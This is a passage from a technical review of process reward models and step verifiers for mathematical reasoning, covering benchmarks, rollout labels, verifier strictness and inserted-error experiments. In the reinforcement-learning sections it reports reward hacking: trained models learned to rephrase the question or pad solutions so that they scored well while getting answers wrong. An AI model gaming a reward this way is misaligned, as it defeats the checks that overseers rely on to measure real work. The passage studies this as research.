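The 2024 model o1-mini has the highest ProcessBench score in the table, but verifiers have probably not got worse since then, as the models were given different prompts. Zheng and colleagues gave o1-mini a prompt written for ProcessBench, and GPT-5 had *Hard2Verify*'s own prompt. The four newer models all had the *LeanPRM* instructions, which were designed around *LeanPRM*'s own labelling rules. Benchmarks differ in these rules, for example on whether a true step without enough justification is an error. The three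 Claude models also score within half a point of one another on ProcessBench, which suggests that the test no longer separates strong verifiers and that some of the remaining "mistakes" are disputes over labels.

PRMBench looks even less informative in this form. The four commercial models identified the first inserted error in only 47% to 49% of cases, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model with no special training for the task, did so in 47.6%. Since such a small model matched the commercial models, the labels or the scoring rule probably limit the scores as much as the verifiers do.

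Fable 5.1's score of 86.0 on *Hard2Verify* measures only whether it can tell that a proof contains an error somewhere. Finding the error is harder. GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of the flawed proofs, but when asked for the first error, it named the right step in only 62.7% of them. Its balanced accuracy at locating errors rose from 70.6 to 76.7 when the researchers had it label every step and took the first one it rejected as its answer.

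Mittal and Arike found a similar gap in *C2-Faith* (2026), which inserts faulty steps into PRM800K solutions. Their three judges were more reliable at detecting that a solution was faulty than at locating the fault, even when an answer within two steps counted as right. An error of two steps may not matter to someone repairing a finished proof, but it can cause a live monitor to raise an alarm before anything has gone wrong, or after the model has built on the mistake.

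On the long traces that He and colleagues collected, the best verifier, GPT-4-turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8. This is the conventional F1, calculated from precision and recall, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table. The scoring verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 29.2. Models built for reasoning had no advantage. o1-preview scored below the small GPT-4o-mini, and DeepSeek-R1 did 36% worse on its own traces than on those of other models. All of these verifiers are old, so these results don't show how well a current model would score.

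Finding errors in these traces is harder than checking a tidy proof because a verifier has to pick them out among abandoned attempts and repeated checks. On average, 27% of the sections were redundant, and about two thirds of the passages where a model reconsidered its work did not lead to the right answer.

### Lenient and strict verifiers

Verifiers with similar scores can fail in opposite ways. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call accepting a flawed solution an under-critical mistake and rejecting a flawless one an over-critical mistake. A verifier can also correctly reject a flawed solution but mark the wrong step as the error.

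On hard proofs, weak verifiers mostly err by accepting incorrect steps. When models judged every step in *Hard2Verify*, GPT-4.1 accepted 98.2% of the correct steps but caught only 14.1% of the incorrect ones. GPT-5 accepted 94.4% and caught 78.7%. In one solution to a problem shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it for only one input. The human annotators rejected the step, while the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the gap.

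Error detection also depends on which model wrote the solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors most easily in solutions by Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the most errors in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Telling a verifier to be stricter can make it catch more errors but also reject more correct proofs. When Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a stricter prompt on *Hard2Verify*, its accuracy on flawed proofs rose from 12.8% to 18.0%, but its accuracy on flawless ones fell from 94.0% to 78.6%. A majority vote over eight critiques brought accuracy on flawless proofs back up to 92.1% but left accuracy on flawed ones at 18.8%. Voting seems to remove objections that only a few critiques raise, but it does little about errors that the verifier usually misses.

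In the strictness study, Zhou and colleagues also changed a verifier's behaviour by adjusting its activations. They had the verifier check each flawed solution 16 times. They recorded its activations just before the paragraphs where it caught the faulty step and just before those where it wrongly accepted that step, then took the average difference between the two. Adding this difference to the activations during later checks made the verifier stricter. At the best setting, it cut Qwen3-8B's under-critical mistakes on MATH problems by a third. A second adjustment, derived from flawless solutions, cut over-critical mistakes by 56.5%.

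The adjustment takes effect before the verifier writes its critique of a step, so the verifier may lean towards a verdict first and write a critique to fit. In one example, a solution wrongly simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The verifier originally repeated this result and approved it, but after the adjustment it redid the arithmetic and got x + 59.

Each adjustment reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other when it is applied to every solution. Zhou and colleagues got better results with a small classifier that first estimates whether a solution is sound and then chooses the adjustment. This improved a 20-billion-parameter verifier from 28.5% to 37.3% on flawed *Hard2Verify* proofs and from 76.2% to 81.0% on flawless ones. But the classifier reads the complete solution, so it would need to be retested on partial solutions.

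On the logic and science problems of *LSR-Ben* (2026), scoring verifiers tended to overlook errors, while language models prompted as critics more often flagged a step that came before the real mistake. An operator therefore cannot assume that a verifier that is too lenient on olympiad proofs will also be too lenient on other problems.

### Damaged reasoning with the right answer

A critic that reads a whole solution can judge the answer instead of the steps. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested for this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*. CoT-Pass@k scores reasoning models by counting a problem as solved only if at least one of k attempts has both the right answer and reasoning that a judge model approves. The metric is useful only if the judge checks the reasoning.

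They took 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models and made four damaged copies of each. The first has a wrong number in the middle and the second lacks the last quarter of the reasoning, but both keep the right answer. The third has sound reasoning and a wrong final answer. In the fourth, the same wrong answer replaces the right one throughout, so the reasoning appears to support it. Three judges, told to concentrate on the reasoning, read every version three times. The table shows how often the majority verdict was to accept.

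| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| Wrong number in the middle, right answer | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| Last quarter missing, right answer | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Sound reasoning, wrong final answer | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Wrong answer throughout | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

The wrong number in the middle of the reasoning had no measurable effect on any judge. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used that number. If later steps did not use it, a judge could reasonably treat it as a typo.

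That objection doesn't explain the last two rows. A solution with the wrong answer throughout contains more errors than one where only the final answer is wrong, yet V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted it more often. They appear to have relied largely on whether the answer agreed with the text before it. R1-distill, the metric's original judge, did not show this pattern, but it still accepted most wrong answers.

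A prefix has no final answer, so a monitor could not use this cue. Without it, a judge might read the steps more carefully or might accept nearly everything, but the audit did not test prefixes. It also did not use frontier models as judges. Taşaltı and colleagues do cite Sun and colleagues (2026), who found that frontier judges passed as flawless up to half of the solutions that combined invalid reasoning with a valid answer.

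### A first error and a wrong answer

Even a verifier that found every labelled error would often misjudge whether the final answer is correct. *Hard2Verify* can't be used to measure how often, because most of its problems ask for proofs. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports a small audit that gives some idea of how often this happens with recent judges. In 25 of the 105 solutions, the answer matched the key but a language-model auditor rejected the reasoning. Those rejections are a model's judgments, and some may be too strict.

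ProcessBench allows a firmer calculation because human experts marked the errors. Across its four sets, they found errors in 521 of the 1,700 solutions with right answers. A verifier with a perfect score would flag all 521, so if it were used to predict wrong answers, its false alarm rate would be 31%.

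## Rollout studies: scoring a prefix by where it leads

Labelling steps by hand requires experts, and even they often disagree. When a problem has a known answer, researchers can instead have a model finish a partial solution several times and count how often it gets the answer right. Nobody has to read the steps, and the method works even when the solution has barely begun. The count estimates continuation value, but many researchers have used it as a stand-in for local validity.

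### From rollouts to a trained scorer

The method goes back to Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program rates a position by playing on from it many times. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect written solutions to problems with known answers, and cut each solution after every step.
2. Give each prefix to a model (the completer) and sample K continuations.
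3. Compare each final answer with the known one and count the successes, k.
4. Turn the count into a label. A soft label is the success rate, k/K. A hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeded and 0 if none did.
5. Train a model to predict the label from the problem and the prefix.

Once trained, the scorer needs neither rollouts nor known answers, but collecting its training data takes a lot of computation. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions with K = 8, which took about 35.6 million rollouts by a later estimate from Zhou and colleagues.

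The early gains were modest. When the scorer chose one of 256 solutions that DeepSeek-67B generated for each MATH problem, it chose a correct one 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.4% for a majority vote and 45.3% for a scorer trained only on final answers. As a training reward, the scorer raised the MATH accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, from 28.6% to 33.0%, while the final-answer scorer raised it to 31.3%.

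### Noise from small samples

Eight rollouts give a rough estimate. If a prefix has a continuation value of 10%, the chance that all eight fail is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Its hard label will therefore be 0 in 43% of cases and 1 in the other 57%, for exactly the same text. Soft labels are noisy too. Their standard error is

√(V(1 − V)/K)

which is 18 percentage points when V is 0.5 and K is 8. Halving it takes four times as many rollouts.

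The noise does more damage when researchers use hard labels to find the first error, because one unlucky step can misplace it. If a solution to a hard problem has ten sound steps, each with a value of 30%, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is only 6% at any given step but 45% for at least one of the ten.

Extra rollouts improve a soft label but can make a hard label worse. The table gives the chance that a hard label marks a prefix as good.

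| Continuation value | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | nearly 100% |

If the last step of a prefix is false and the completer recovers from it one time in ten, 64 rollouts will almost certainly label that step as correct. Wang, Li and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. The hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time at K = 4, and less often as K rose further, which they attributed to false positives. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) models the same rule and concludes that positive labels based on only a few successes are the least reliable, so it uses the success count to help decide which examples to trust.

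A scorer can also learn how far to trust its own estimate. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train on the pair (k, K) instead of the ratio. Their scorer outputs an estimate μ of the continuation value and a concentration κ, and its uncertainty is

√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

With μ = 0.5, a κ of 3 gives an uncertainty of 0.25 and a κ of 24 gives 0.10. Training penalizes a narrow estimate far from the observed count much more than a wide one. Li and colleagues tested the scorer on mathematics problems with images, where it chose among 16 candidate solutions and marked down those with many uncertain steps. Averaged over four benchmarks, its choices were correct 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more often than those of a standard scorer trained on the same data, depending on the base model. The uncertainty can also help decide when to stop sampling.

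### Bias from the model that continues

Unlimited rollouts would remove the noise but leave a bias, because a strong completer may recover from a false step and a weak one may fail after a sound step. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, show both errors in a scorer they trained on rollout labels. One problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and then treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The scorer gave that step 88.9 out of 100. In another solution, it gave 40.3 to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 to decimal 23.

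These are chosen cases, but Xie and colleagues also compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K, and the two agreed only 61% to 67% of the time. A larger completer did not help. A 32-billion-parameter general model reached 63.1%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 65.5%. The 86% in *Math-Shepherd* came from a small sample of much easier problems.

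Xie and colleagues repaired the labels in two ways. First, they had a language model read each successful rollout, and they counted the rollout as a failure if it explicitly corrected the step under test. Second, they trained a scorer, replaced any label that differed from the scorer's output by more than a set threshold, and trained again. The score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 after the first repair and 57.4 after both. The first repair changes what the label measures. A rollout that recovers from an error is a success in terms of continuation value, so counting it as a failure moves the label towards measuring validity.

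Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, looked at which way the errors go by running completers on ProcessBench solutions, where the true first error is known. On problems that a completer rarely solves from scratch, its labels tended to place the first error too early. On problems that the stronger completer usually solves, they tended to place it too late, because the model kept recovering until the errors piled up. Ding and colleagues correct for ability by dividing the value by V₀, the completer's success rate from scratch:

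label = min(V/V₀, 1)

On a problem that the completer solves 30% of the time, a prefix that leaves the rate at 30% gets a label of 1 instead of 0.3. The paper uses these adjusted labels only within two steps of the apparent first error and uses hard labels earlier in the solution.

Ding and colleagues' best scorer averaged 59.1 on ProcessBench, ahead of the 56.5 for the one trained on PRM800K's human labels. The lead comes from the easier problems. It scored 80.9 against 68.2 on grade-school problems, but 45.9 against 50.7 on OlympiadBench. It accepted only 47.8% of the flawless olympiad solutions, compared with 87.3% for the scorer trained on human labels, so it still tends to mark correct steps as wrong when the problem is hard.

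### Rollouts against human and model judgements

The most direct comparison of label sources is *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three kinds of labels. They then tested how well each resulting scorer found the first error in a solution and how well it chose the best of eight solutions, averaging the second result over seven benchmarks.

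| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) | The same 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The three scorers rank in opposite orders on best-of-8 and ProcessBench. Their differences are small on best-of-8, where a plain majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all three. The gaps on ProcessBench are much larger. The rollout-trained and judge-trained scorers are the fairest pair to compare because only their labels differ. Their biggest difference was in false alarms on hard problems. The rollout-trained scorer accepted 41.3% of flawless OlympiadBench solutions, while the judge-trained one accepted 97.1%.

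Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Best-of-8 counts choosing such a solution as a success, so a scorer isn't penalized for missing the wrong step. ProcessBench's hardest set has 259 of these solutions. A scorer trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data found the wrong step in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for the one trained on human labels.

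In more than 40% of solutions, several open scorers also gave their lowest score to the final step, which normally contains the answer. They seem to work largely by checking the answer. That helps in choosing among finished solutions, but a monitor has no final step to check in an unfinished trace.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution for training only if the rollouts and the judge model placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a scorer trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The released 7-billion-parameter scorer, trained on a larger dataset with the same filter, reached 73.5. The team also tried requiring more than one successful rollout before calling a step correct, but every increase in the number required made the results worse. Correct steps on hard problems often have low success rates,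 so a higher threshold would reject more of them.

How to combine scores across a solution also depends on what each score means. If each one is the probability that a step is valid, it makes sense to multiply them or take the lowest. But if they are continuation values that rise from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, their product is 0.38, while the chance of a right answer is now 0.95. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked much better for rollout-trained scorers, while the product or the minimum worked better for the others.

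### Scoring progress

A continuation value can mislead a search because it also credits a step with earlier progress. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give the example of a search that can keep only a few partial solutions. When it ranks them by value, it keeps a step that lowered the chance of success by 5 points and drops one that raised it by 20, because the first started from a better position. They therefore score the change each step makes and add that score to the value.

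The change depends on who continues. Setlur and colleagues call that model the prover, and they show that a very strong prover is uninformative because it succeeds whatever the step was. A prover that makes K attempts and can recognise a right answer has a success rate of

1 − (1 − V)^K

If a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% of the time after another, the gap between the steps is 20 points. With four attempts, the gap widens to 42 points (34% against 76%), and with 32 it shrinks to 3 points. In searches with the Gemma 2B model, a prover with four attempts did better than one with two or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the 9-billion-parameter version was a better prover than the larger model.

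Searches guided by these scores were more than 8% more accurate than using a final-answer scorer to choose among finished solutions. But training failed when Setlur and colleagues rewarded a model with the continuation value under a strong prover, because the model learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a rephrased question, so the value was high even though the step had contributed nothing.

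### The Prefix Utility Model

Zhou and colleagues train their Prefix Utility Model (PUM) on prefix gain, which is the success rate from a prefix minus the success rate from scratch, rather than the change from the previous step. They estimate both rates by having a group of small models, the students, attempt each problem. If a student solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts alone and in 5 of 8 with the prefix, the gain is 0.375.

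The prefixes came from 20,000 solutions that seven open models wrote for MATH problems. Zhou and colleagues cut each solution at fixed points from 10% to 90% of its length, with the last cut falling before the answer. Six student models, averaging about 2 billion parameters, then each continued every prefix eight times. Some students gain more from any prefix than others, so the researchers rescaled each student's gains to a common mean and spread before averaging them. This took 6.72 million rollouts and, by their estimate, about an eighteenth of the computation used for *Math-Shepherd*.

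PUM does not learn to predict the average gain directly. It learns from 280,000 pairs of prefixes for the same problem, each with a label for which one helped more. Some pairs come from neighbouring cuts in one solution. Others come from different solutions and differ in length by at most 5%, so that PUM can't simply learn to prefer longer prefixes. A difference too small to trust counts as a tie, or leads to the pair being dropped if the students disagree about its direction. PUM gives each prefix a score U, and the training objective, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the probability that prefix a is better than prefix b as

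1/(1 + e^(−(U(a) − U(b))))

Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%.

The subtraction in the gain formula matters less here than the name suggests. Both prefixes in a pair belong to the same problem and so have the same baseline, which means that for each student

gain(a) − gain(b) = value(a) − value(b)

Zhou and colleagues would have gotten the same labels, apart from the rescaling, if they had started from continuation values. PUM's advantage over value-based scorers probably comes from other choices, such as averaging several students and comparing prefixes across solutions. Because PUM is trained within problems, a score of 2 on one problem need not mean the same as a score of 2 on another, so an operator using it as a monitor could not set a single alarm threshold without further calibration.

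The strongest results come from beam search, where the scorer judges unfinished solutions. At each stage the solver writes up to 256 more tokens for each of N candidates, the scorer ranks the resulting prefixes, and only the best few continue. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems with Llama-3.1-8B as the solver. All four scorers use the same base model.

| Scorer | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
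|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 43.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 23.0% |
| Value-based scorer (PQM) | 42.8% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Scorer linking steps to the outcome (CRM) | 50.2% | 53.2% | 57.8% | 65.6% |
| PUM | 57.4% | 60.0% | 68.0% | 73.6% |

With the standard PRM, searching more widely made the answers much worse. A search keeps whatever scores highest, so with more candidates it is more likely to find one whose score is too high. Zhou and colleagues probably added to the problem by rating each prefix by its lowest step score, since a difficult step could lower that rating but a harmless extra sentence would not. In one example, both searches solved a problem about teacups, but PUM's solution took 195 tokens and the PRM's took 478. The PRM's solution repeated its conclusion and then started to restate the problem. With Qwen2.5-3B as the solver, however, the PRM's accuracy on the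 same problems rose from 66.4% at N = 4 to 69.2% at N = 100, while PUM's rose from 71.8% to 78.0%.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment compares two ways of using rollouts, though they present it as a comparison of correctness and usefulness. Their standard PRM learned from the hard labels in *Math-Shepherd*, which record whether any of eight rollouts succeeded. The experiment does not show how a scorer trained on human labels, or a strong critic, would have done in the same search.

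Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model can learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from each scorer, with and without a reward for the final answer, and tested it on about 900 problems. When trained with the final-answer reward alone, the model scored 55.2%.

| Scorer | Scorer's reward only | With final-answer reward |
|---|---|---|
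| Standard PRM | 47.9% | 53.6% |
| Value-based scorer (PQM) | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| PUM | 57.2% | 58.1% |

Under the PRM's reward alone, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, because the model learned to write longer solutions that scored well but were wrong more often. The PRM's reward was the step's score minus 0.5, so any step scoring above 0.5 got a positive reward, even if it made no progress. PUM's reward was the change in score from one segment to the next, so a segment that made no progress should get almost no reward. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also collapsed under the value-based scorer, which rewarded changes too. PUM beat the final-answer reward by only about 18 problems when used alone and 26 when combined with it, which is weak evidence that PUM is better. The evidence that PUM is better than the other two scorers is much stronger.

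PUM helped more on the 5,700 problems that the base model had never solved. After 20 training steps, the model trained with PUM's reward was about 21 points ahead of the one trained with final-answer rewards, which needed more than five times as many steps to catch up.

The rollouts also give evidence about how early a failing trace can be recognised. The average gain rose from cut to cut in solutions that ended correctly, but in those that ended wrong it stayed near zero at the early cuts and fell sharply at the later ones. The opening parts of many wrong solutions apparently did no harm, so even a perfect scorer of gain would have detected little there.

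### Validity against future success

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses "process reward model" in the validity sense, one of the term's two meanings. Xie and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both argue for this sense on the grounds that a step is right or wrong whichever model completes the solution, so a label that changes with that model is a bad label. Setlur and colleagues reply that a score is meant to produce more right answers, and that a model exploring a hard problem may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one.

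The two sides want a score for different purposes. Someone who has to repair a solution or rely on a proof needs to know where it is wrong, and a high chance of recovery doesn't help if the error stays in the text. Rollout labels are weakest for this purpose, as the false claim that 481 is prime illustrates. Someone choosing which of several partial solutions to continue needs to know which is most likely to succeed, and a list of valid steps can be misleading about that. An early alarm for wrong answers also needs to estimate the chance of success, because a validity checker would stop many traces that would have recovered.

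A forecast of success has to match the model that will continue the prefix. Zhou and colleagues found that a prefix that helped one student was more likely to help another if the two had similar success rates. They also trained two variants of PUM. The one that gave most weight to the weakest students worked better with Llama-3.1-8B, and the one that gave most weight to the strongest worked better with the stronger Qwen2.5-32B. The standard PUM still helped to choose among solutions by Qwen2.5-32B, a much larger model than any of the students, so some of what it learned transfers.

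A scorer can also lose its advantage over majority voting when the model it scores improves. In *Math-Shepherd*, before Mistral-7B's reinforcement learning, the scorer chose correct solutions to 37.3% of MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After the model had trained on rewards from that kind of scorer, the vote was ahead, by 42.3% to 41.1%. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the scorer had become too weak for the improved model. Training may also have removed the mistakes that the scorer could detect and left the ones it couldn't.

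## Inserted mistakes: how errors spread and how often models recover

Rollouts show how often a prefix leads to a right answer, but not how much of the risk comes from one particular mistake. Prefixes that contain mistakes tend to belong to hard problems, which the model might have failed anyway. To isolate the effect of a mistake, researchers take a trace that ended correctly and add the mistake themselves. The usual procedure is as follows:

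1. Have the model solve a problem, and keep the trace if the answer is right.
2. Alter one step, for example by changing "the total is 210" to "the total is 200".
3. Delete everything after the altered step.
4. Make the model continue from there, and check whether its answer changes.

The later steps have to be deleted because they would still contain numbers based on the correct total. It also matters that the model continues its own text. Jia and Mu (2026) point out in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that if they asked for the answer in a new message, the model could solve the problem again.

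### Ignored, corrected or carried forward

Jia and Mu mainly tested Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They used GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (logic, language and arithmetic puzzles). They altered steps a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through each solution. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an operator. On MMLU and BBH, they inserted a verbal error, such as ruling out the right option or confidently asserting a wrong one.

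They then sorted 21,238 continuations by what happened to the error. Suppose a shopper has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but in the altered step she buys 7 and has 12. A continuation ignores the error if it gives the total as 8, corrects it if it explicitly changes the 7 back to 3, and carries it forward if it gives the total as 12.

| Problems | Accuracy with no inserted error | Corrected | Ignored | Carried forward |
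|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 1.6% | 94.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 36.3% | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% | 40.9% |

The split between ignored and corrected errors is unreliable. A language model made many of these judgements, and when Jia and Mu tried four versions of its instructions, the "ignored" share of the continuations that ended correctly ranged from 4% to 89%. The last column is more reliable because it depends only on whether the final answer was wrong, but the BBH figure is too high. Human annotators reviewed 35 BBH continuations that the software had marked as carrying the error forward, and found that it had misread the answer in 14, which were correct. In a small random sample, their corrections lowered the BBH count from 11 of 25 to 6 of 25, compared with 4 of 27 for MMLU. BBH still has the highest rate, but by a much smaller margin.

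Even so, most of the inserted errors did not reach the answer, which contradicts the compounding formula's assumption that nothing repairs a mistake. But the experiment covers only the 7,691 of 11,390 problems that Gemma had first solved, because a trace that was already wrong can't show the effect of an added error. This leaves out the problems on which a model makes most of its own mistakes, so recovery in ordinary failing traces is probably rarer than the table suggests.

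### Difficulty or type of error

Another weakness of the comparison between datasets is that only GSM8K had numerical errors. Jia and Mu therefore added verbal errors to GSM8K and numerical errors to multistep arithmetic, a BBH task in which the model evaluates long expressions. The table shows how often each kind of error reached the answer.

| Inserted error | GSM8K (easy) | Multistep arithmetic (hard) |
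|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Numerical and verbal errors both spread more on the harder task. Jia and Mu fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. That probably understates the importance of type. On the hard task, numerical errors were more than three times as likely as verbal ones to reach the answer, presumably because the later arithmetic used the altered number but not the verbal claim. The analysis also defines difficulty by the group of problems a question came from, so the share attributed to difficulty includes the effects of every other difference between the groups.

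The size of a numerical error made little difference. On multistep arithmetic, adding 1 to a number led to a wrong answer 68.1% of the time, and more than doubling it did so 64.5% of the time.

Jia and Mu consider the results within MMLU their cleanest evidence, because all its subjects use the same four-choice format. Errors reached the answer in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, and in 52.2% of cases in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. But guessing alone would give 25%, so if Gemma knew the answers to 15% of the college mathematics questions and guessed the rest, it would score about 36%, and nearly 60% of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Almost any disturbance could change a lucky guess, so in some of the cases counted as errors carried forward, the answer may have changed for reasons unrelated to the content of the mistake.

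Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three datasets and carried more errors forward: 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BBH. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, carried errors forward in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases. This training may well have taught it to check its work. However, Jia and Mu altered the written solution that follows the model's thinking, not the thinking itself. If the thinking was still part of the input, the model could have copied the correct values from it. Its accuracy without inserted errors was also unusually low, at 38.5% on GSM8K against a published figure of about 85%.

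### Early and late mistakes

Knowing whether early or late mistakes are more dangerous would help with monitoring, but two studies from 2025 seem to disagree. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, found that late mistakes do more damage. They altered numbers in four-step GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, which had an accuracy of 95.8% on these problems. Accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points when the error was in the second step, 29.6 in the third and 51.7 in the last. In three-step solutions, replacing an operator with its opposite lowered accuracy by 17.9 points at the second step and 56.8 at the last.

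They attribute this to the model becoming committed to its line of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that when the error is in the last step, there is no later step to fix it. The toy model with repair predicts the same pattern. Each additional step after the error removed roughly half of the damage, which would put the repair rate r near 0.5 per step for these easy problems, far above the arbitrary 0.09 in the earlier example.

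That estimate is shaky because the paper's appendix gives different drops for numerical errors: 59.9 points at the second step, 60.5 at the third and 61.7 at the fourth. By those figures, an error's position hardly matters, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Its correction system, ASCoT, which checks late steps more strictly, offers some indirect support for the main result. On GSM8K, with a different model, ASCoT's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 84.3% when the researchers gave all positions equal weight.

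In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the first step matters most. They sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach. They stopped the thinking there, made the model answer, and called the first step incorrect if the answer was wrong. With the DeepSeek model, full traces that began with an incorrect first step had 40% lower accuracy than those that began with a correct one. The gap was still between 33% and 43% when they grouped the problems by difficulty.

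Liao and colleagues inserted no errors in this experiment, so it does not measure the damage an error causes. A first step can be valid in every line and still lead to a wrong answer because the solution is unfinished. A trace that has nearly solved the problem by its first "Alternatively" is more likely to reach the right answer than one that has barely started. The result suggests that a prefix scorer could forecast the outcome early, but it is weaker evidence that early errors are fatal.

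In a second experiment, they did insert errors. They took the written conclusion of a correct trace, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and used the rest to start a new trace. In one version they also changed the final number by 1 or 10. The DeepSeek model then reached the right answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the number was correct. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%. Although the mistake comes at the beginning of the new trace, it is in the last step of the solution. In the paper's example, all the geometry is right until the last line, where 100 plus 13 becomes 103. The experiment therefore resembles the ASCoT study's test of last-step errors, and in both studies such errors did a lot of damage.

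The reasoning in the two studies also differs in length. The faulty first steps that Liao and colleagues collected for a benchmark averaged 1,355 tokens, more than four times the average of about 298 for Qwen2.5-7B's complete GSM8K solutions in the ASCoT study.

Jia and Mu's results don't settle whether early or late errors are more likely to reach the answer. Overall, 33.5% of their early errors reached it, compared with 27.4% of those in the middle and 22.5% of the late ones, which is the opposite of the ASCoT result. But their latest errors came three quarters of the way through, so they did not test the last step. When they compared only continuations with three or four steps left, the rates were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, with no steady trend. Errors with many steps left were also more likely to reach the answer, although the toy model predicts the reverse. Long solutions usually come from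 hard problems, and the difficulty probably outweighs the extra chances to recover.

These experiments do not contradict one another, but they do not support a general rule that early or late errors are worse. The problem's difficulty for the model and whether later steps use the faulty result would be better guides for a monitor than the error's position. The one clear exception is an error in the last step, when stopping the trace saves almost no computation.

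Liao and colleagues found that some models can recover from a bad opening. Their benchmark, LaBoR, pairs 53 competition problems with faulty openings written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and keeps only openings from which that model and a larger model from the same family failed to recover. Seven of the eight open models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower when continuing from the faulty opening than when starting afresh. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, solved only 47.2% of the problems, but did equally well either way.

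Openings can still be useful for deciding which attempts to continue. Liao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B score the first 512 tokens of 64 attempts at each problem and continued only the best 16. A majority vote over those 16 was about as accurate as a vote over all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens. Openings of 256 tokens worked less well, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge.

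### A model's own mistakes

An inserted mistake replaces a step the model got right, whereas a natural mistake comes from a failure in the model's own calculation or understanding, and that same failure may keep the model from noticing it. Several studies suggest that the difference between the two kinds of mistake is large.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models fail to correct errors because they can't recognise them. He put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and compared how often the model reached the right answer. His measure of the difference is

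blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

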